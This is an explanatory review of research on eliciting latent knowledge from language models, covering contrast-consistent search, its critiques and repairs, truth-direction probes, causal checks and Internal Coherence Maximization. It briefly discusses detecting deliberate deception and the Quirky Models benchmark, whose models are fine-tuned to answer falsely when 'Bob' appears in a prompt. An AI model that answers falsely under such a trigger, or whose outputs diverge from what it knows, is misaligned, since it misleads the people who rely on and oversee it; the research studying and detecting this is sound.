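Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when a model's output is false by putting a list of questions with absurd answers before each test question. The answers included a United States life expectancy of 10 years and the moon as the site of the 1992 Olympics. A model that imitates its context should then be more likely to answer the test question wrongly.

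On UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the most direct evidence that CCS could separate a model's knowledge from its output, but it comes from one model. On the other models, the list changed zero-shot accuracy by about 3 points or less, and sometimes improved it, so they provided little test of whether CCS stays accurate when a model's outputs get worse.

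The reason UnifiedQA did worse is also unclear. Burns and colleagues found that a list with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may have disrupted the model's outputs rather than led it to imitate falsehoods. Its most likely outputs on film reviews were "positive" and "negative" without the list, but many were irrelevant with it, including a lot of numbers.

The 83.8% comes from UnifiedQA's encoder. CCS was less robust in the decoder, which is closer to the output. Its accuracy there fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as much as zero-shot accuracy did. The experiment shows that earlier activations can remain informative when a prompt disrupts the output, but Burns and colleagues said they had not tested whether CCS can detect deliberate deception.

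### Choosing which end means "true"

The last two rows of the loss table have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss does not determine a probe's orientation. Because Burns and colleagues kept the better orientation on each test set, no reported accuracy could fall below 50%.

This choice hardly matters for a probe with 95% accuracy, since a few labelled examples would be enough to make it, but it matters more for weak results. Fair coin flips on 400 test questions would average about 52% under this rule. Useless probes can average more than that, because a direction that happens to correlate with the answers scores above 50% whichever way it points. If the accuracies of such probes were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, they would average 55% under the rule. The proper baseline for GPT-J's 61.7% is therefore somewhat above 50%.

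Burns and colleagues also described how logic could identify which side of the probe means "true". Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22+59=237" on opposite sides. One must be true and the other false, so the statement that both are true must be false. The side where the probe puts this combined statement is therefore the "false" side. This method needs no labels, but it works only if the model also represents the truth of combined statements and the probe can detect it.

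Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this idea to make CCS fully unsupervised. Laurito, Belrose and colleagues (2025), in *CCS-Lib*, a software package for these methods, describe a version of CCS that instead uses a small amount of supervision to avoid the ambiguity. It applies Platt scaling, which adjusts a probe's scores with a multiplier and an offset, normally fitted to labelled examples. A negative multiplier reverses the direction.

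### Attempts at repair

Researchers soon tried to make CCS more reliable, especially on autoregressive models. Bashkansky and colleagues investigated why it did poorly on them and reproduced an improvement that Belrose and Alex Mallen had reported earlier in 2023. They also compared CCS with a baseline called "early exit", which reads the model's answer from a middle layer as if it were the last. If early exit does as well as CCS, the advantage of CCS comes from choosing a better layer rather than from searching for consistency.

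In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) replaced the CCS loss with one based on the midpoint of each contrast pair and the displacement between its two members. At one setting, the new loss gave a probe with almost the same weights as CCS. Another setting seemed to give a more accurate probe than CCS, though they called this finding tentative.

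Belrose, Mallen and colleagues worked on a larger redesign in spring 2023, which EleutherAI published a year later as *VINC-S*. It extends the principal-component method by choosing the direction v that maximises a weighted sum of four quantities:

- the variance of the scores;
- how strongly the scores of a statement and its negation move in opposite directions;
- how little the score changes when the statement is paraphrased;
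- optionally, how far apart the average true and false statements are on a set of labelled examples.

The best v is an eigenvector of a single matrix, so the computation gives the same direction every time and needs no random starts. The sign of v is still arbitrary, and the team used labelled examples to set it.

They evaluated the method on the Quirky Models benchmark, whose models were fine-tuned to answer truthfully when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder questions with "Bob". Averaged over all layers, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary principal-component method and 0.63 for subtracting the average false statement from the average true one, which requires labels. The team considered the experiments "largely unsuccessful" because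 none of the additions clearly improved generalisation. Rewarding opposite scores for a statement and its negation, the original idea behind CCS, made the results slightly worse, while rewarding variance helped.

Schouten and Bloem came to nearly the opposite view of variance. One of their methods keeps only the covariance from the identity above and searches for the direction along which the two members of a pair are most opposed. On the three datasets where the principal-component method had failed at the full stop, this method reached 93% to 99%. It also removed the dependence on random starts. On one inference dataset, CCS probes had ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts, and the new method gave 82%. Schouten and Bloem tested on the same kind of data they trained on, while the EleutherAI team tested transfer to a setting where the model answers falsely. Neither set of experiments gives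 much reason to expect one weighting to be best for both settings.

Their method also ranks directions, which can show when a dataset contains more than one contrast. One direction stood out clearly on Amazon reviews, while two stood out on COPA, a set of questions about the more plausible cause or effect of an event. CCS usually did little better than chance on COPA. When Schouten and Bloem read the examples that scored highest and lowest along the top direction, they found it mostly tracked whether an option described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction gave the correct option 70% of the time. A researcher without labels could tell from the ranking that COPA was ambiguous, but the ranking put the wrong direction first.

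## Proofs and control tests of what the truth probe has found

CCS can find features other than truth on tasks besides COPA. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, then at Google DeepMind, had the same problem in 2023 while trying to build a deception detector that would compare a model's claims with what CCS found inside it. They came to believe that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* contains their proofs and experiments.

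### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

Take any property h that equals 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question begins with a vowel. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0

score = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

This probe assigns probability 1 to "Yes" for both "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22+59=237?" because both questions begin with a vowel. Its loss is zero on both, even though its answer to the second is wrong.

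Real probes never reach exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with any loss. Given a trained probe and any set of answers, one can build a new probe by replacing both probabilities p with 1 − p wherever the trained probe disagrees with the chosen answer. The pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), which has the same consistency loss of 0.01, but the score falls from 0.85 to 0.15 and the answer flips. Farquhar and colleagues keep the confidence loss the same too by using a symmetric version that also rewards probabilities close to 1.

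A low loss alone is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth. But the theorems don't prove that training would ever find the vowel probe, or that a linear probe could compute it from the activations. That depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others. Here they come from the model, the prompt, the type of probe and the optimiser. Farquhar and colleagues think the burden of proof lies with supporters of CCS, since nobody has given a theoretical reason to expect linear probes to find knowledge rather than one of many other things.

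Even if the search is restricted to linear probes, they can still overfit. Burns and colleagues usually trained on 600 pairs, or 1,200 activations, and each GPT-J activation has 4,096 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can fit almost any pattern of answers to the training questions. Most of these probes would fail on new questions, so the loss on unseen pairs is a useful check. In a replication of CCS that Farquhar and colleagues cite, Fabien Roger found that this loss was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than a probe that always outputs 0.4. The trained probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, but still tended to rate the right answer higher. Burns replied that overfitting matters less for an unsupervised method, because researchers can train on the hard questions too.

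### Irrelevant words and other people's opinions

The experiments used Chinchilla (an autoregressive model with 70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion parameters) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss out of ten, but Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS from 50 random starting points for each prompt format and reported all the results. They also applied two simpler methods to the differences h⁺ − h⁻. One took the first principal component, and the other used k-means to sort the points into two clusters around two centres.

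The first experiment added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the other half. Both members of a contrast pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra word and no better than chance with it. The principal component and k-means instead separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the answer.

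One reader found this puzzling, because a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both members of a pair the same probability and have a high consistency loss. One of the researchers replied that the probe had learned a combination of two features. Suppose a direction has the value +1 for texts with "positive" and "Banana" or with "negative" and "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. The two members of each pair then have opposite values, and the added word determines which one is +1. The values average zero across texts with "positive" and across texts with "negative", so centring does not remove this direction. The researcher said that unpublished plots of the activations supported this explanation. Truth has the same structure, because "positive" is correct after a favourable review and "negative" after an unfavourable one, so a normalisation step that removed every such combination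 would also remove truth.

The added words affected the results less where the right answer was more prominent. On DBpedia, where the task was to identify a text's topic, the principal component and k-means still found the right answer in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found it and sometimes found the added word. The added words also had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5.

Real data would rarely contain anything as odd as "Banana", so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this with Chinchilla and the original T5, but it took several with the instruction-tuned T5. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe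 may have detected only whether the final "positive" or "negative" matched the earlier one. The experiment therefore shows that an opinion can distract these methods, but not that the model has a feature for what Alice believes.

In a third experiment, the prompts implied Alice's opinion without stating it. In the worked examples before each question, she identified topics correctly except when the topic was "company", which she avoided because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, while the simpler methods remained accurate. Neither version of T5 showed the effect.

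*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* includes a failed attempt to replicate this on Mistral-7B, a model a tenth the size of Chinchilla. None of the CCS probes adopted Alice's view, and most were highly accurate. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represented Alice's view less clearly. When the examples showed Alice avoiding the word, the model's own accuracy on texts about companies fell from 96% to 39%, while the principal-component method stayed at 100%. The unsupervised method thus recovered answers that no longer appeared in the model's output, as its supporters had hoped.

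Farquhar and colleagues also searched unsuccessfully for cases in which CCS clearly found someone else's beliefs. They built a dataset of claims that implied a political position associated with mistaken beliefs, but the resulting probes were inconsistent and had low accuracy. Most of them still assign a 90–95% probability to the hypothesis that CCS can find such beliefs. A bug or a weak model might explain the result, or the hypothesis might be wrong.

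### Prompt wording and agreement between methods

Ordinary changes in a prompt's wording also affect what these methods find. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy on Chinchilla improved when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. Laurito and colleagues considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous and used the CommonClaim dataset instead. There, the same instructions raised the accuracy of the principal-component method from 66% to 79%. A probe trained with labels scored 81% with either prompt, so the information was equally available and the instructions seem to have made it more prominent. Someone without labels could not tell which wording worked better.

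Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. They took this as support for Emmons's argument that contrast pairs matter more than the consistency loss. This is fairly weak evidence, because two different methods might still fail on the same difficult questions. The stronger evidence is that k-means, which does not use logical consistency, was about as accurate as CCS on Chinchilla and varied much less between random starts.

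Farquhar and colleagues recommend testing a new method by adding distractions to the prompts and measuring how well its answers match the distraction as well as the correct answers. They also want evidence that the feature the method finds reflects the model's own knowledge rather than knowledge in general, which includes the knowledge of a character the model is simulating. The first check is easy, but there is no agreed way to do the second.

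### Random directions and the number of truth-like features

In independent tests reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. They argued that consistency alone can't guarantee that a probe has identified truth.

Roger tested untrained probes with random weights. On datasets where a probe trained on labels reached at least 90% accuracy, the random probes averaged about 75%, helped by a scoring rule that keeps the better of each probe's two orientations. Much of CCS's apparent success on easy datasets therefore requires no training. Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do as well on most models and datasets. Farquhar and colleagues used random probes as their lower baseline.

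Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. Perpendicular directions can carry the same information, so this doesn't show that the model has at least 20 truth-like features. For example, if true statements lie near (1, 0) and false ones near (−1, 0), the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) both separate them perfectly. Burns suspected something like this and wanted to know whether the 20 probes gave different answers.

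Another of Roger's tests seemed to support Burns, but it cannot establish that there is only one feature. Removing the direction between the average true and average false activations reduced the accuracy of both CCS and labelled probes to about 50%. However, a reader generated artificial data with two independent dimensions that each predicted the label, and removing the difference between the averages again left nothing for a linear classifier to use. Comparing the 20 probes' answers on questions where truth and common opinion differ would be more informative.

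### Could further constraints narrow the candidates?

One reply to the theorems is that they cover only a statement and its negation, and researchers can add other constraints. If the probe also had to treat "A and B" as true exactly when it treats both A and B as true, the vowel probe would fail, because the combined question begins with the same letter as A whatever B is. EleutherAI's redesign of CCS added a different constraint, penalising probes whose scores changed under paraphrase. Contrast pairs also rule out some candidates by cancelling much of what two texts share. On this view, each further constraint leaves fewer candidates, until a little extra evidence is enough to choose between them.

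Farquhar and colleagues agree that better constraints would probably exclude trivial distractions such as "Banana". But they expect other people's beliefs to survive them, because a coherent set of false beliefs obeys the same logic as a true one. Predicting internet text probably requires a model to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, so there may be many candidates. They add that a very capable model may simulate agents as knowledgeable as itself, and that such an agent might be wrong only about the point in question.

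Questions with known answers cannot separate candidates that disagree only where people don't know the answer, as with the direct translator and the human simulator. This may be a greater difficulty than the length of the list, because ten well-chosen questions with known answers could in principle single out one of about a thousand candidates, if the candidates disagreed on those questions.

Adding more constraints could also exclude the feature researchers want. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model's beliefs obey the laws of probability, because even approximate consistency across many beliefs takes an enormous amount of computation. A strict test might then select a simple, consistent fiction over the model's real but slightly inconsistent beliefs.

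They are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to help directly with alignment, and about 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency methods in general. They would change their minds if they saw evidence that a model stores its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, a loss function that theory gives good reason to expect will identify the model's own knowledge, or an objective way to tell whether a set of candidates includes that knowledge.

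### Cluster normalisation

Cluster normalisation removes distractions before the search begins. Laurito and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair, (h⁺ + h⁻)/2.
2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the h⁺ activations, then do the same separately for the h⁻ activations.
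4. Train CCS, or find the first principal component, on the normalised activations.

Truth has opposite values in the two members of a pair, so averaging them should cancel truth but keep "Banana". One cluster should therefore contain the "Banana" prompts and another the "Shed" prompts. Within the "Banana" cluster, the combined feature is +1 for every h⁺ and −1 for every h⁻, so centring now removes it. Truth still varies within the cluster, so centring does not remove it.

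The table gives average accuracies on Mistral-7B. The first two rows use film reviews, and the last uses CommonClaim without the extra instructions.

| Prompts | CCS | CCS with cluster normalisation | Principal component | Principal component with cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed" type words added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
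| No planted distraction | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |

Normalising by cluster recovers much of the lost accuracy when the distraction is a random word. When the distraction is Alice's opinion, the method helps CCS but hardly changes the principal-component result. Most ordinary CCS probes were near chance on these prompts, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion, so a distraction can stop a probe from finding truth even when the probe doesn't predict the distraction. The pattern was similar on most of the other five models, but the method made results worse on Phi-2.

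Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of prompt wording, and Laurito and colleagues say that it does not distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's. Like centring a whole dataset, it also weakens the truth signal in any cluster where one answer is much more common than the other. The method could therefore remove part of the truth signal when a feature correlates with the right answer.

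### Negation, logic and new tasks

If a direction represents truth, it should separate true statements from false ones however they are phrased. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* with four kinds of probe trained on labelled statements. Their results are evidence about whether a general truth direction exists, not about whether an unsupervised method would find it. As a control, they trained the probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model, so the probes were detecting something that pretraining had created.

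Testing a probe on negated statements can reveal whether it has learned a shortcut. A probe can classify "Paris is in France" correctly by checking whether the city and country match, but that check gives the wrong answer on "Paris is not in France". Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negations across six topics. The probes generalised on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann reported came from the models rather than the probes.

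The trend is suggestive, but any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard. Work by Schouten and Bloem also casts doubt on the explanation that the probes failed because of the model. They gave Llama-2-7B four versions of each statement about a city, with the right or wrong country and with or without "not". Their method found a direction that separated true from false in all four versions, and two others, one for negation and one for the truth of the statement without "not". So this model did have a consistent truth direction on one of the topics where Bao and colleagues' probes failed. Training a probe only on plain statements does not favour this direction over the shortcut.

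The layer may also matter, since Bao and colleagues used layer 12 and Schouten and Bloem used layer 16. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that directions in early layers may reflect surface features such as negation, and that a more stable truth direction appears in later layers. The depth at which truth becomes linearly readable differs between questions that need several steps of reasoning and those that need only a remembered fact, so studying a single layer can give misleading results.

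Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on single statements could classify statements joined by "and" or "or". All four kinds of probe succeeded on Llama-3.1-8B, mostly with higher scores for "and". These results don't establish that the model computed the truth of the whole statement, because a probe that merely counted the true parts would rank every true statement above every false one for each connective, giving a perfect AUROC. A probe that ignored the first part would still score about 0.83 on "and" if each part were independently true half the time. The probes also generalized to question answering, which is harder to explain as an effect of sentence form.

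### Adding causal checks

A probe may read a feature that the model never uses. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, try to exclude such features by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answer. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For each question, the method has three stages:

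1. Find the features that differ most between a prompt containing the correct answer and prompts containing wrong ones. Choose the layer where copying in the activation from the correct-answer prompt most increases the probability of the correct answer.
2. Add and subtract a small amount of each feature, and keep those that make the correct answer sufficiently more likely.
3. Add the remaining features to the activation, and record the model's new answer.

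Park and colleagues report an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS. These averages don't match their main results, which cover six combinations of model and benchmark and average 83.4%, compared with 74.0% for CCS. The 78.5% figure is the CCS result for one model on TruthfulQA.

The design is a more serious problem than the arithmetic. The first two stages need the correct answer to the same question on which the method is then tested. The method looks for changes that make the model more likely to give that answer, applies them, and counts how often the model gives it. CCS does not use the correct answer, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better at finding hidden knowledge. The ablations remove parts of the procedure but keep the correct answer as an input.

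A simple control would supply a wrong answer as the target. If the method produced wrong answers almost as often as it produced correct ones, its accuracy would mostly reflect its ability to push the model towards a chosen answer. A version without labels could treat each possible answer as the target in turn and choose the one with the strongest causal effect. Even then, a feature for Alice's opinion might pass the test, because the model may rely on her opinion when the prompt presents her as an expert.

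## Training a model on labels it generates itself

A model can label examples and train on those labels, but this may only reinforce the mistakes it already makes. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in June 2025, tries to avoid this by judging the labels together. It searches for labels that the base model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. People write the task description and the rule for what counts as a contradiction, but they don't label any examples.

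### How ICM scores a set of labels

Each example is a claim that the model must label "True" or "False". The claim may be an answer to a question, a solution to a maths problem, or a statement that one response is better than another. If D is the set of examples labelled so far, with claims x and labels y, its mutual predictability is

P(D) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples in D)

To compute one term, ICM puts all the other claims and their labels in a prompt, adds claim i, and records the log probability the base model gives label i. The sum is close to zero if the model can confidently infer each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels follow a single concept the model already has. The sum is strongly negative if the labels look arbitrary.

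The other part of the score, I(D), counts contradictions between pairs of labels. Two solutions to the same maths problem cannot both be true if their final answers differ. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true either. The full score is

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues started with α at 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 when the search was rejecting too many labels.

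### Four claims worked by hand

The example uses two pairs of claims, in this order: "Cats are mammals" and "Cats are not mammals", then "22+59 is 81" and "22+59 is not 81". Exactly one claim in each pair is true. The probabilities in the table are invented, and α is 1.

| Labels | Probability of each label given the other three | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False (all correct) | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
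| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 |
| True, False, False, True (arithmetic wrong) | 0.4 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| False, True, False, True (all wrong) | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |

The second row shows why ICM needs a penalty for contradictions. Base models tend to continue patterns, so after three "True" labels they predict a fourth, whatever the claim. Labelling every claim "True" therefore makes the labels highly predictable but useless. The formula counts each of the two contradictory pairs in both orders, so the penalty is 4.

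The last row reverses every correct label. CCS cannot distinguish the reversed labels from the correct ones, but ICM can, because its labels are words. A base model has learned from text which claims people call "true", so it should find the reversed labels harder to predict. ICM can therefore identify the correct set without labelled examples, but it relies on how people use the word "true".

The result also depends on α. If α were 50, the same probabilities would give the correct labels a score of −21.1 and the all-True labels −14.3, so the penalty would be too weak to stop the all-True labels from scoring higher. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, and added a step to repair them.

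Without the consistency rule, the search almost always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell only moderately. The maths rule offers less protection against uniform labelling, because it forbids two "True" labels but would let the search label every solution "False".

### The search

With 2,560 examples there are 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible sets of labels, far too many to score. ICM therefore builds up a set one example at a time:

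1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that could contradict existing labels have a much higher chance of selection.
3. Give it the label that the base model finds most probable, given the other labelled examples.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and adopt the best one if it raises the score.
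5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has changed by Δ ≤ 0, keep the new set with probability exp(Δ/T), and otherwise return to the old one.

The temperature T falls as the search proceeds, following T = 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n, with a floor of 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at the first step and a 21% chance at step 1,000. Accepting some worse sets of labels early on helps the search escape from bad starting labels. The approach borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that also becomes more selective over time.

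Starting with eight labelled examples is a compromise between labelling none and labelling the whole dataset. With none, the model has too little context about the task. When Wen and colleagues started with the whole dataset labelled, either at random or with the model's own first guesses, the search often got stuck. The eight labels don't have to be right. On TruthfulQA with an eight-billion-parameter model, starting with only wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because later steps could correct them.

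The finished labels can serve as examples in a few-shot or many-shot prompt, or as training data for fine-tuning.

### Results on questions with known answers

Wen and colleagues converted three benchmarks into true-or-false tasks. The model judges solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), proposed answers to questions (TruthfulQA), and which of two responses is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). They used base Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two. The figures below come from a revised version of their paper.

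| Task | ICM | Golden labels | Crowd labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verification | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on the first two tasks and beat crowd labels on the third. It also did much better than CCS, even though the CCS figures use the best layer and the better orientation. The Alpaca result does not show that ICM judges responses better than people do. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority vote of four, so some of ICM's advantage may come from avoiding one person's idiosyncrasies.

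On TruthfulQA, ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8B model and about as well as golden labels with the 70B model. This fits the idea that a better base model has more to elicit, but the comparison covers only two models and one task.

Wen and colleagues thought the results looked too good to be true, so they reran the method on files with the labels removed, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code on another model. But Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) later found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA leaks information about the golden labels. Under this rule, two answers to the same question must share a label if their golden labels match, and have opposite labels otherwise. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the dataset includes London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as answers with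 the same golden label. If the model correctly marks one of them as wrong, the rule forces it to mark the other three as wrong too.

The TruthfulQA result is therefore not fully unsupervised. The leak probably does not explain the whole result, since accuracy fell only moderately without the consistency rule. The rules for maths and paired comparisons do not depend on golden labels in this way.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether the accuracy of the labels was all that mattered. They added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as examples in a prompt. ICM's labels consistently worked better. Its mistakes seem to fit the model's understanding of the task, so they interfere less than random ones.

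### Author gender and poems about the sun

ICM was also about as accurate as golden labels at guessing bloggers' gender from their posts, scoring 80% compared with 60% for human annotators. The experiment was meant to study a skill that base models already have, not to improve gender prediction.

It is unclear how much of the model's advantage over the annotators came from ICM. Wen and colleagues reported about 65% accuracy for the base model without examples, but Shrivastava and colleagues got about 75%, perhaps partly because they formatted the prompt differently. Shrivastava and colleagues got only 78% with golden labels, so by their figures the model had most of its advantage over the annotators before any elicitation.

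ICM's failure on the poems about the sun, by contrast, involved a preference that the model, Llama 70B, had no information about. The model can easily detect the word "sun", but its only instruction was to judge which poem was better. That instruction does not favour poems about the sun, and labels that follow an ordinary idea of poetic quality are at least as coherent as labels that follow the sun.

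ICM therefore elicits whatever concept the model associates with the task description. It can't discover what a particular person wants if that differs from the usual meaning of the words. The failure is also a useful control, because ICM should have succeeded here if golden labels had been leaking into it.

### Two assistants trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chat assistants, in two experiments. In the first version of the paper, they used ICM with a Claude 3 Haiku model to label 6,000 of nearly 400,000 comparisons between responses, judging which response was "more helpful, harmless, and honest". They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the whole set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human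 labels for the same data.

They then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model, for 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of comparisons against the other. The reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the comparisons, so the result depends on how well that model judges responses.

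Both assistants were much weaker than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of comparisons against the one trained with human labels. Anthropic had trained the released model for longer, on more data and with a better reward model. Wen and colleagues said that using the older Claude 3 Haiku for the experiment's reward models was an oversight. The 60% figure shows that ICM can replace human labels in a modest training run, but it doesn't show that ICM would have improved the released model.

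The revised version of the paper replaced this experiment with one on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A reward model from Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants about equally on average. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, but lower on maths and code. The revised paper suggests that the human labels for maths and code were of higher quality.

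The reward model results don't fully fit the argument that unsupervised methods gain an advantage as models improve. With 5,000 human labels available, ICM did slightly better than human supervision on Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Most of the difference came from two hard sets of questions, which the stronger model learned to answer from human labels but answered not much better than chance with ICM. Wen and colleagues predict that the advantage will reverse again once models are broadly superhuman.

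The newer experiment also needed a different algorithm, because the original ICM must fit many labelled examples into one prompt, and a single example from an assistant's training data may take up thousands of tokens. The scalable version works as follows:

1. Have the base model label everything, and repair contradictions.
2. Split the data into parts. For each part, fine-tune a model on all the others and use it to relabel that part.
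3. Where labels contradict each other, keep the one the model is most confident about and change the others to match.
4. Repeat with the new labels.

This version still predicts each label from the others, but it omits the temperature rule and does not compute U(D). It is closer to ordinary self-training with a consistency check.

### How much simpler methods recover

Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM were responsible for its results. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, published in January 2026, they tested simpler methods on the same datasets. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and golden labels each method closed:

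share recovered = (accuracy of the method − zero-shot accuracy) / (accuracy with golden labels − zero-shot accuracy)

The simplest method put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This recovered 53–93% of the gap to many-shot prompting with golden labels, depending on the dataset. Fine-tuning on predictions made with such prompts recovered 62–96% of the gap to fine-tuning on golden labels. Random labels contain no information about which claims are true, but the examples still show the model the kind of task and which words to answer with. On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labelled example came within one percentage point of prompting with golden examples.

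Random labels were less effective on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61%, compared with 68% for golden examples. Bootstrapping closed much of this gap:

1. Get the base model's predictions on some training examples without any examples in the prompt.
2. Put eight of these predictions, half "True" and half "False", in a prompt to label a new batch.
3. Use the new labels in a longer prompt, with 128 examples for answering test questions directly, or 32 for producing labels to fine-tune on.

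Shrivastava and colleagues also enforced consistency after each round. For instance, if two solutions to a maths problem gave different answers, only the one the model was more confident about could keep the label "True". Bootstrapping with consistency recovered 83–100% of the gap when used with prompting and 91–99% when used with fine-tuning. Reusing only the most confident predictions helped little after the first round.

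ICM's elaborate search therefore seems unnecessary on these datasets. A researcher who mentored the study had been enthusiastic about ICM, but reported becoming "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing" in a comment on Wen and colleagues' forum post. Another reader, who was replicating ICM, thought that consistency and words such as "truthfulness" in the task description mattered more.

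Mutual predictability could still matter despite these results, because bootstrapping chooses each new label based on earlier ones and so tends to make labels mutually predictable without measuring this directly. The experiment with random errors also suggests that coherent labels are more useful than equally accurate incoherent ones. Together, the two studies suggest that coherence helps but can be achieved with less computation.

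ICM takes much more compute than bootstrapping. Each step of ICM rescores every labelled example, so the total work grows with the square of the dataset's size. Shrivastava and colleagues took hours on four H200 processors to label 256 examples with Llama 70B using ICM, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the official code, although the original team confirmed their settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then dropped to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would require golden labels, which someone who needs an unsupervised method doesn't have. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

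A formatting mistake also affected the original experiments. The prompts ended with a space, which Llama models normally attach to the start of the next word, so the models mostly predicted numbers. Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt contained no examples and more when it contained randomly labelled ones. Some of the original baselines were therefore too low, which made ICM's improvement over them look larger.

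Golden labels had a clearer advantage on larger datasets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training sets from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about 10 percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55%. The researchers did not test ICM at this size. Large sets of correct labels probably teach the model something new, which elicitation cannot do.

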